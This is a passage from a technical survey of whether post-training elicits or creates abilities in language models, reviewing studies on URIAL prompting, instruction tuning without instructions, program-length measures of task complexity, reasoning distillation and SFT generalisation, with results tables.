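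These percentages overstate how similar the two models are in use. The base model always continued from text that the chat model had written, so it never had to start an answer well or recover from its own mistakes. A single early token can determine whether the rest of the answer is a refusal, a list or another question.

Lin and colleagues therefore also tested base models on their own, using a fixed prompt called URIAL. The 1,011-token prompt contains general rules for an assistant and three worked examples. The example answers start by engaging with the question, give the details, often as a list, and end with a friendly summary. In one example, the user asks for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer offers sympathy, a warning and better suggestions. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the models' answers to 1,000 requests on a scale of 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy,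 depth, engagement and safety. The table shows the average ratings.

| Base model | Plain template | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not listed | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With no change to their weights, the two stronger base models were rated slightly higher than their tuned versions. This is good evidence that they already had what they needed to answer these requests. However, the ratings depend on style as well as content, and the open models were weak on coding and mathematics with or without tuning. Lin and colleagues say that training may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

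The lead did not extend to other models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers to a question and a follow-up out of 10.

| Base model | URIAL, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned version, first answer | Tuned version, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
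| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 5.55 | 8.06 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

Only two of the base models that Zhao and colleagues tried with URIAL, Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B, did better than their tuned versions on the first answer. Lin and colleagues had used both models in the original study. Follow-up answers were worse with URIAL in every case, partly because its examples have only one turn. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73. Adding more examples stopped helping after about 10 to 30.

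They also found that URIAL's results depended partly on its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most likely token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, the Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the first answer, close to its 7.00 with URIAL. Random sampling made the base model much worse but hardly affected the tuned one. Tuning therefore works partly by removing unlikely tokens that would spoil an answer, which brings out what the base model can already do.

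When Zhao and colleagues deleted the questions from the examples in the URIAL prompt and kept only the answers, Mistral scored 6.94, almost the same as with the full prompt. With only the questions it scored 5.90, worse than with no examples. Pairing each question with another question's answer lowered the score to 5.04. The base models apparently needed to see what a good answer looks like, but not that an answer should address its question.

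### Training without instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found the same pattern in training. They finetuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's answers with every instruction deleted, so the data didn't show how a request relates to its answer. An AI judge compared this model with one trained on the full LIMA data. The answers-only model won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4% against the same model. Results were similar for OLMo 7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining, although many developers now do.

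A base model already seems to match requests with their answers. Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of requests and tested whether the model gave each request's own answer a higher probability than the other request's answer. Llama 2 7B did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% afterwards. The base model gave other continuations, such as a further question, a higher probability than either answer. Raising the probability of answers in general was enough to make the right one the most likely continuation.

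They then trained models on a single narrow task, where even the style of the answers was wrong for most requests. The table shows how often each model beat the instruction-tuned version of the same base model.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
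| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Models finetuned only on mathematics problems mostly wrote a normal recipe when asked for tiramisu, but finetuning on chess data, which map players' ratings to lists of moves, did little or nothing to make models follow instructions. Chatterjee and colleagues found that models often followed instructions better after training on prompts alone, which is also consistent with instruction tuning mainly bringing out what is already there.

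Such results still leave a possible role for learning, because a small change can be hard to find. In an online summary of *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt compares the token counts from Lin and colleagues to chess. A weak program might pick the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but knowing which of its other moves to change takes real skill. To see whether the changes in instruction tuning are of that kind, he and his colleagues wrote a set of rules by hand and multiplied the resulting probabilities with those of the base model:

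p(w) = p_base(w) × p_rules(w) / Z

The three rules take about 20 lines of code. The first steadily raises the score of the token that ends the answer from 0 to 15 over the first 250 tokens. The second makes a fixed change to the scores of fifteen tokens, for example penalizing "<", which begins the template's markers, and "I" and "should". The third subtracts 1.5 from the score of any token that has already appeared in the answer, which multiplies its probability by about 0.22 before rescaling. With these rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version.

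The rules contain no facts, skills or examples of requests with answers, so this is a very clear case of elicitation. But the model with the rules still lost about three in four comparisons against a 7-billion-weight model tuned on only about 1,000 examples. The rules account for the change from ignoring requests to answering them, but for much less of the quality of the answers.

### Altered instructions and wrong answers

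Researchers can also test what tuning teaches by removing or corrupting part of the training data. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained a T5 model with 770 million weights on 756 tasks from Super-Natural Instructions and tested it on 119 others. A normal prompt contained a task definition and one or two worked examples. In one experiment, they cut each definition down to the list of allowed labels, or removed it if the task had no fixed labels. This barely changed the scores. In another, they replaced the example in each training prompt with one that had the right format but a wrong answer. This also made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task, and correct examples were only slightly better with 200.

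Much of the improvement came from following the answer format. On classification tasks, 27% of the untuned model's answers were allowed labels, and 12.78% were correct. After training on one item per task, 97% were allowed labels and 43% were correct, which is about the 42.6% expected from picking an allowed label at random. This gain therefore isn't evidence that tuning added an ability or brought out a hidden one. With 200 items per task, the model reached 52% correct, so only about nine points of the total 39-point gain went beyond guessing.

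The same problem can distort comparisons between models. On these tasks T0 scored 34.03%, below random guessing, because only about 65% of its answers were allowed labels. When Kung and Peng restricted its answers to the allowed labels, it scored 51.31% and outperformed the model they had trained.

Definitions may matter more than the first experiment suggests. Its prompts still contained two worked examples, from which a model could infer the task. Wei and colleagues removed the instructions in a setting without examples and found that performance on unseen tasks dropped sharply. Alpaca 7B, which had been trained on more varied requests, lost nearly ten points on free-text tasks when Kung and Peng shortened the definitions at test time. They tested no model with more than 7 billion weights.

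Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, changed the answers instead. They used multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law, and four base models with 7 to 70 billion weights. First they prompted each base model with worked examples to find out which questions it got right. They then built training sets of equal size, and added general instruction data to each:

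- questions the base model got right, with the correct answers
- questions it got wrong, with the correct answers
- the same questions it got wrong, with the model's own wrong answers.

Models trained on questions they already got right did best. On tests from other fields, they scored about 10 points higher on average than models trained on correct answers they had not known. Those two sets contain different questions, and the second set is presumably harder. The third set removes this difference by pairing the second set's questions with the model's own wrong answers. Models trained on these wrong answers scored higher than those trained on the correct ones in 45 of 48 comparisons. Llama 2 13B, for example, scored 52.13% on further medical tests after training on its wrong answers to medical questions, and 35.06% after training on the correct ones.

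Ren and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning aligns requests with knowledge the model already has. The models that did best after tuning were those whose answers stayed closest to what the base model had given when shown worked examples. Putting the facts the model lacked into the prompt during training removed much of the harm. This also fits their conclusion, because the model then did not have to memorise those facts.

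Correct answers may have done so much damage for another reason. The base model would not have picked any of the answers in the second set. A model could therefore fit that data by learning to avoid the answers it would otherwise pick, which would ruin its performance on questions it had been getting right. After such training, Mistral 7B scored 29.35% on history tests, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Like the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, this result shows that SFT on unfamiliar facts can go badly wrong. It is weaker evidence about skills, which the training sets did not vary.

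### Copying a stronger model

Distilled data could in principle pass on a stronger model's abilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models finetuned to imitate commercial chatbots. The finetuned models took on the chatbots' style and persona and followed instructions better, but fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing the gap, which is also a reason for caution about LIMA's results, since they rest on crowd workers' preferences.

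Imitation works better when the answers show more of the stronger model's work. Olmo 3 Think reached 94.4% on MATH after SFT on long solutions from other reasoning models, using far more data than the early imitation models did. The failure of those early models is therefore evidence about training on short chat answers, and cannot be a general limit on SFT.

Two 2025 papers, *s1* by Muennighoff and colleagues and *LIMO* by Ye and colleagues, applied LIMA's idea to reasoning and found that about 1,000 examples could be enough there too. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, count both papers as evidence that the model already had the ability. But Li and Liu cite *LIMO* for almost the opposite point, that good demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself.

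We can't tell which of these readings is right from the number of examples. A thousand long solutions may contain much more information than a thousand short replies, and the starting model may already have been trained on worked solutions in mid-training. Comparing the finetuned model's pass@1 with the starting model's pass@k on the same problems would be more informative. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning may be less superficial than the token comparisons for chat models suggest.

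### How many bits does it take?

The evidence so far comes in different units: numbers of examples, of trainable weights and of words in a prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put them on one scale by asking how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score. For a task T and a target score δ, they define the task complexity as

C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program P whose average score on T is at least δ

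A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it has to handle language as well as arithmetic. Now let the program use a model with weights θ, without counting the weights towards its length. The shortest program of this kind has length C(T, δ | θ), and the difference

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

is the information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis holds that there are many useful tasks for which C(T, δ) is large and C(T, δ | θ) is small.

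No procedure can compute the shortest program in general. Any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound, however, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote many programs and kept the shortest for each score. The programs were Python scripts, and standard software libraries did not count towards the length. Each script came with one of the following:

- a compressed prompt, with worked examples and sometimes a description of the task
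- compressed training examples, which the program unpacks and uses to finetune the model
- the weights of a trained LoRA adapter, usually at 16 bits each.

The model itself compresses the text, so the compressed length is roughly the model's loss in bits, summed over all the tokens. This length is a fairer measure than the number of examples, because an example that contains nothing new to the model adds almost nothing to the length.

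The models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. Most experiments used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining, so mid-training, which comes later and includes task-formatted data, can't explain their results. On GSM8K, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with a minimal prompt. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The shortest programs were mostly prompting programs, whose scripts alone take up 3,704 bits. If this program was one of them, the prompt added only 654 bits, about the length of 82 letters of plain text.

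Other tasks gave similar results. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. On IFEval, all three models needed a little over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, finetuning on a few examples among those of middle length, and adapters among the longest.

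Small gains at the top were much more expensive. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, nearly 300 times as long as the one that gave 72.2%, and even the largest programs did not improve on that substantially. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled point at which a program stops being short, so they report the whole curve of length against score. That seems right, but it means that the curve can't settle the dispute without a decision about which score counts as having the ability. (They also use it to answer critics who point to steady gains from more finetuning data.)

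Pretraining made high scores possible. With randomly set weights, none of the programs got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. Post-training then reduced the number of bits needed to reach high scores. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, while for the post-trained version, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. The post-trained models had seen training data for both tests, which may explain part of this reduction. Mid-training, which takes place between the two versions, may also have contributed.

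Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3 went from at most 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K, and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. No program in the study brought the pretrained model to those levels. This could mean that later training created something new, or that a better program exists but has not been found. The bounds on program length can be loose. The program that brought SmolLM3 to 58.4% was 50 billion bits long, enough to store a complete set of new weights, although the data used to train those weights compress to roughly 30 million bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the finetuning would presumably be far shorter.

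The study also does not estimate C(T, δ), because that would require finding the shortest program that solves the task with no pretrained model, and there is no practical way to do so. The amount of information in the model, I(T, δ; θ), is defined in terms of C(T, δ), so it remains unknown too. The claim that these tasks are complex to begin with is therefore an assumption, though a very plausible one for mathematics in ordinary language.

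Even an exact figure would not always distinguish eliciting a skill from creating it, because a short program can do a lot of computing. The rules of chess and a procedure for learning from self-play fit into a few kilobytes, yet running them for long enough can turn a network that plays at random into a very strong player. Measured by program length, that skill would count as superficial. This objection is weak for a prompt of a few hundred bits, which leaves the weights unchanged and runs in seconds, but much stronger for reinforcement learning, where a short script and an automatic checker can drive millions of attempts.

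## When does finetuning teach something new?

If finetuning only selects a style, a small number of examples should improve a model about as much as a large number. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on tasks with checkable answers. They finetuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models separately on school mathematics, programming, instructions with constraints, and multi-hop questions, which require combining facts, such as what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The training sets had between 100 and about 10,000 examples.

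Scores kept rising with more data and roughly followed a power law:

P = aD^(1/b)

P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are fitted constants. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so the curve gives a score of about 35% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after the full 7,500. On programming, b is 23.43, and the fitted score rises only from 33% with 100 examples to 40% with 10,000. The programming curve is much closer to what the hypothesis predicts.

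Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort wrong answers by type of mistake. In both mathematics and multi-hop questions, most of the improvement in format came from the first 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew. They also finetuned Llama 3 8B on two different sets of 1,000 examples. The model trained on LIMA's general examples scored 14.7% on GSM8K, and the one trained on GSM8K problems scored 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answers to these same problems 84.4% of the time, which is a further reason to distrust preference judgements as a measure of ability.

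Raghavendra and colleagues scored single attempts without worked examples and did not measure pass@k, so some of the gain could come from the model giving correct answers more reliably rather than learning something new. The short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for GSM8K also suggest this.

A smaller experiment tested whether a model could use a fact placed in its prompt. The facts were 100 news events from after Llama 3's pretraining, and each question needed one further step, such as naming the father of the artist with the year's most streamed song. The base model answered 34% correctly, a LIMA-tuned model 48%, and a model first trained on older multi-hop questions 71%. Recall of the events can't explain the difference, because the prompt always included them. However, the multi-hop training also taught a format that restates the event and splits the question into steps,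 and a good prompt might have achieved some of the same effect.

### Retraining only the output layer

Another way to test for superficial change is to limit which part of the network can change. A model's last layer multiplies its internal state h by a matrix W to get the raw score of every token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, froze the rest of Llama 2 and trained an addition to this matrix:

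scores = (W + ΔW)h

They chose ΔW to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of Llama 2 Chat. The altered model can favour different words, but everything it computes before the last layer stays the same. The table shows percentages, with mathematics measured on GSM8K. Higher is better for everything except harmful answers.

| Version of Llama 2 | Mathematics, 7B | Truthful answers, 7B | Harmful answers, 7B | Mathematics, 13B | Truthful answers, 13B |
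|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 34 | 66 | 6.6 | 23 |
| With the URIAL prompt | 4.9 | 41 | 7 | 17.7 | 50 |
| Finetuned on LIMA | 5.8 | 42 | 84 | 11.4 | 51 |
| Output layer retrained | 14.0 | 66 | 0 | 22.6 | 55 |
| Chat version | 23.0 | 68 | 0 | 32.4 | 71 |

Changing the output layer removed the harmful answers, but it recovered only 53% of the chat model's gain in mathematics for the model with 7 billion weights and 62% for the one with 13 billion. One problem was to find the total cost of some pastries. The base model added the prices per dozen and ignored how many dozen there were. With the new output layer, it set out each multiplication correctly but then wrongly added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the right total, $694.

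Part of the gain in mathematics was clearly elicitation. Chen, Perin and colleagues learned a similar adjustment from the 7-billion-weight chat model and applied it to the raw scores of the 13-billion-weight base model, whose mathematics score rose from 6.6% to 16.8%. The smaller base model reached 11.1% with the same adjustment, so some of the ability must have come from the larger model itself.

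### How much of the objection survives?

Post-training researcher Nathan Lambert rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis but still thinks post-training is mostly elicitation. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the start of a season, and post-training to the aerodynamic work that then makes the car much faster. He objects to the word "superficial". A few thousand examples can change a model's results on chat benchmarks, he argues, but those gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on many tests, which is a large change even if the behaviour was latent.

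Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills. But he thinks it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and often safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data. In a later lecture, he traces the view of post-training as "just style transfer" to about 2023 and replies, "Look how far post-training has come!" His position depends partly on how he defines post-training. He counts mid-training as part of it, so "elicitation" for him includes stages that can add billions of tokens of worked solutions.

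Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to both sets of experiments. In response to the rising curves, they argue that the hypothesis needs a stated performance level, because the last few points on a task may take far more information than the first. They repeated the output-layer method with Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K and found that it gave neither short programs nor high scores. They also see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a linear layer can read it out.

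The second reply is convincing. A prompt may add only a few hundred bits, but it affects the computation in every layer. Retraining Llama 2 7B's output layer can change about 131 million weights, but it leaves the computation in all the earlier layers unchanged. The gap in mathematics shows that chat training changed those earlier layers, but that change could have brought out an ability the base model already had.

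The reply about performance levels is also right, but it considerably weakens the original claim that a small set of examples is sufficient. On the fitted curve for Llama 3 8B, 100 examples are enough to reach 35%, but reaching 62% takes 7,500. The claim therefore fails for school mathematics at the higher target, and a defender who can choose the target afterwards can always save the claim by choosing a lower one. The claim that the underlying ability comes from pretraining could still be true, because neither Raghavendra and colleagues nor Chen, Perin and colleagues checked what the base models could do in many attempts.

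### Distilling reasoning at scale

The largest gains from SFT alone come from training small models on the written reasoning of stronger ones. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes four generations of such training data. The models in the table have 7 billion weights.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
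|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 15.0 | 8.0 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

OpenThinker3 averaged 55.3 across 12 tests, slightly higher than two models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning (52.9 and 51.6). Its training set has 850,000 mathematics examples, 250,000 code examples and 100,000 science examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

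The last generation had only 20% more examples than the one before but scored 14.6 points higher on AIME 2025, so size alone doesn't explain the progress. Guha and colleagues had run more than 1,000 controlled experiments to choose the recipe, most of them with 31,600 examples each. Collecting up to 16 answers to each question from the teacher was an effective way to enlarge the dataset. Drawing questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing many. Filtering out doubtful answers made no significant difference. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 although it scored lower on the same tests, so a teacher's own score is a poor predictor of how useful its answers will be.

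These scores don't show how much of the ability was new, because the starting model had already been through instruction tuning and Guha and colleagues report no pass@k comparison with it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) makes such a comparison for a similar model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every number of attempts tested. By contrast, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with few attempts but fell behind them as the number grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its reinforcement-learning version did.

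*Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) also reports that distillation substantially raised pass@k for a small Microsoft model, and that reinforcement learning then added about 7 points. So the ceiling on reinforcement learning does not always apply, at least when the model has been distilled first.

A single long answer can contain several attempts at a problem. *ReJump* (2025), which maps the steps in models' reasoning, found that distilled models mostly reasoned more like their teachers than like their base models. The solutions they tried were right less often than those the base models tried, but they tried more solutions, and more varied ones, before settling on an answer. Comparing 64 short answers from a base model with 64 long ones from a distilled model therefore favours the distilled model. Giving both models the same total number of tokens would be fairer.

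### Where the answers come from

The loss function puts almost no limit on what SFT can introduce, since it pushes hardest on the tokens that the model was least likely to write. Reinforcement learning has to wait for the model to produce a success. GRPO, a common method, samples a group of answers to each question and gives answer i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

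If all the answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and the question contributes nothing to the update. With groups of eight answers and a success rate of one in a thousand, this happens about 99.2% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) draws the same contrast between SFT, whose loss always carries information about the correct answer, and reinforcement learning, which needs a starting model with some chance of finding it.

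But SFT works the same way on examples that contain nothing new. What it can add depends on where the examples come from. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion weights. They sampled 256 answers to each problem in a mathematics training set and finetuned the model on up to eight of its own correct answers per problem. In another run, they used correct answers from a copy of the model trained with reinforcement learning.

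| Training | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| SFT on the reinforcement-learning copy's answers | 80.5% | 74.2% |

Both SFT runs used the same loss and starting model, but one improved performance on new problems by 0.8 points and the other by 11.6. The better answers weren't longer than the originals and didn't contain more words such as "wait", so Kim and colleagues could not identify what made them better.

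Even the 11.6 points may be elicitation. In these small models, reinforcement learning raised accuracy without increasing the number of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. To study distillation from a stronger teacher, Kim and colleagues trained one model only on the teacher's answers to questions that the base model could already solve. They compared it with DeepSeek's distilled model, which had trained on about 800,000 answers. Both became more accurate, but only DeepSeek's solved noticeably more problems over many attempts.

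Kim and colleagues conclude that a teacher's reasoning style raises a model's accuracy, but that the model needs new knowledge to solve a wider range of problems. Their comparison can't fully separate style from knowledge. DeepSeek's data may also have differed in amount and variety, and a procedure for solving a new kind of problem isn't clearly either style or knowledge. The loss is unlikely to explain the difference, since both cases used the usual SFT loss.

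### Does SFT generalise?

A model might also copy a teacher's answers without learning a method that works elsewhere. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* with two tasks whose rules they could change. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative directions such as "left". Each task had a text version and an image version.

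The table shows success rates under the new rules for Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. The navigation figures count single steps instead of whole routes.

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

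SFT failed badly, particularly in navigation, but reinforcement learning gained only about three points in the card game. Chu and colleagues also helped reinforcement learning by starting with a model that had been through some SFT, which stabilised the format of its answers, and by using a checking program whose feedback let the model revise wrong answers.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Every Sokoban training prompt named the same four commands: up, down, left and right. When a test prompt replaced them with numbers, the SFT model never succeeded. The researchers then kept the numbered prompt but had the scoring program accept the old words. Success returned to 93% for a Qwen model and 90% for a Llama model. The models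 could still solve the puzzle, but they had learned to ignore a part of the prompt that never changed in training.

The remedy was to vary that part, such as by assigning random words to the four commands in each example. A second change added written reasoning to the answers. These are the Qwen model's success rates in per cent.

| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Sokoban, numbered commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, as trained | Cards, face cards worth 11 to 13 | Cards, five cards |
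|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 6 | 0 |
| Varied prompts, answers only | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 7 | 1 |
| Reasoning, fixed prompts | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 86 | 26 |
| Reasoning and varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 89 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed commands but barely helped with face cards worth 11 to 13, which call for sums the model hadn't practised. Reasoning helped with the face cards and the harder puzzles. SFT with both beat reinforcement learning in almost every case. The one clear exception was five-card games, where the Llama model solved 37% after reinforcement learning and 23% after SFT.

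This is good evidence against the claim that SFT can only memorise, but weaker evidence that SFT is better than reinforcement learning. The reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on each task, so SFT was teaching a method that reinforcement learning had helped to find. The reinforcement-learning baseline was also poor in places. For example, the Llama model solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles of the kind it had trained on.

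The length of training also affects what a model learns. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, finetuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning from Qwen3-32B. After one pass, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but had improved little in some other subjects and had become worse at following instructions, as earlier studies had reported. Over eight passes, most of these scores dipped, recovered and ended above the base model's. Answers became very long during the dip and then shortened. With the same batch size and number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave better results than one pass over 20,000 (59.9% against 46.8% on GPQA-Diamond).

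They also varied the training data. "Countdown" is an arithmetic game much like the card game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Training data | Qwen3-14B: MATH500 | Qwen3-14B: AIME 2024 | Qwen3-14B: GPQA-Diamond | InternLM2.5-20B: MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 44.1 | 53.7 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 80.3 |
| The same, with only the final solutions | 82.4 | 17.0 | 48.3 | 57.9 |
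| Mathematics with short human solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 38.4 | 45.7 |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 91.5 | 41.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |

Training on examples of Countdown, a toy game, nearly tripled Qwen's score on competition mathematics. The examples contain backtracking and checking but almost no mathematical knowledge, so Qwen must already have had the knowledge it needed. InternLM, which started from a lower score, gained almost nothing from Countdown but gained 26.6 points from training on reasoning about real mathematics. Qwen's gain from Countdown therefore looks like elicitation, and InternLM's gain from the mathematics data is a better candidate for new learning, though Ren, Wang and colleagues did not measure pass@k for either model.

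The base model's strength also affected the main experiment. Trained on the same mathematics data, Qwen3-14B improved in many subjects, while Qwen3-1.7B gained little or got worse and kept writing very long answers. Ren, Wang and colleagues suggest that weak models copy the length of the reasoning without learning to use it. In another comparison with the same questions and number of updates, SFT beat reinforcement learning on all five reasoning tests, although the two runs used different amounts of computation. Neither method seems to have a fixed advantage in generalisation when the prompts, answers and length of training can vary.

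### What a clean test would need

Distillation from a much stronger model is the best-supported case of SFT creating a capability, because it has raised pass@k as well as single-attempt accuracy. Results on problems harder than those in training also suggest that SFT can do this. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared SFT on two selections of reasoning examples from the same pool, each followed by identical reinforcement learning. SFT covered difficulty levels 1 to 5, reinforcement learning went up to 10 and the test up to 15. On types of problem left out of SFT, the Olmo 3 7B model trained on the more diverse selection solved 16.9 percentage points more of the problems within eight attempts. It led at every level of difficulty, and the gap widened with more attempts. The choice of SFT examples evidently affected what the model could solve after reinforcement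 learning. But the study compared two finetuned models, so it doesn't show what the base model could have solved by itself.

A cleaner test would use a skill that the base model is very unlikely to have seen in training, such as solving puzzles in a newly invented formal system. The model's training data would have to be public and the checkpoint taken from before mid-training, since PRISM showed how much reasoning performance that stage can add. Answers should be hard to guess and easy for a program to check. The prompt should state any facts the puzzles require, so that learning those facts could not explain a gain.

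For a fair comparison, researchers would then need to give the base model the best available prompt, worked examples and as many tokens in total as the finetuned model. The number of attempts also limits what they can conclude. If a model fails all of k independent attempts, its success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k) with 95% confidence. For the 256 attempts that Kim and colleagues used, this upper bound is about 1.2%. Showing that a success rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures on the same problem, with no successes.

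Finally, researchers would finetune copies of the base model on equal amounts of data from different sources:

- the base model's own correct answers
- a stronger model's answers to problems the base model sometimes solves
- a stronger model's answers to problems it never solved.

Each copy would train on varied prompts until its scores stopped improving, then be tested on new puzzles, including harder ones and ones with changed rules. Suppose the base model had failed some of these puzzles in tens of thousands of attempts. If only the copy trained on the stronger model's answers could solve them, the new ability would have to come from the content of those answers. If the copy trained on its own answers did just as well, the training would have brought out an ability that the base model's attempts had not revealed.

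## What changes inside the network?

A base model and its tuned version have the same layers and number of weights, so researchers can compare them part by part. If tuning mostly elicits abilities, the tuned model should use parts that the base model already had. If tuning creates abilities, the tuned model might have new parts, or new connections between old ones.

### How to compare two networks

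The simplest comparison, used in PRISM, measures how far training moved the weights but not what effect that had.

Researchers can also feed both models the same text and compare their activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The cosine similarity of two such lists a and b is

cos = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), starts with a table K for each model that holds the similarity of every pair of examples, measured from their average. It then compares the tables:

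CKA = tr(K_base K_tuned) / √(tr(K_base²) tr(K_tuned²))

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. CKA stays at 1 if tuning only rotates all the activations together.

Neither measure shows which activations cause a behaviour. Activation patching tests this by copying activations from one run into another. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one with Seattle in place of Paris. They then ran the false statement again, but replaced the activations of one token at one layer with those from the true statement. If the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true", those activations carried the relevant fact.

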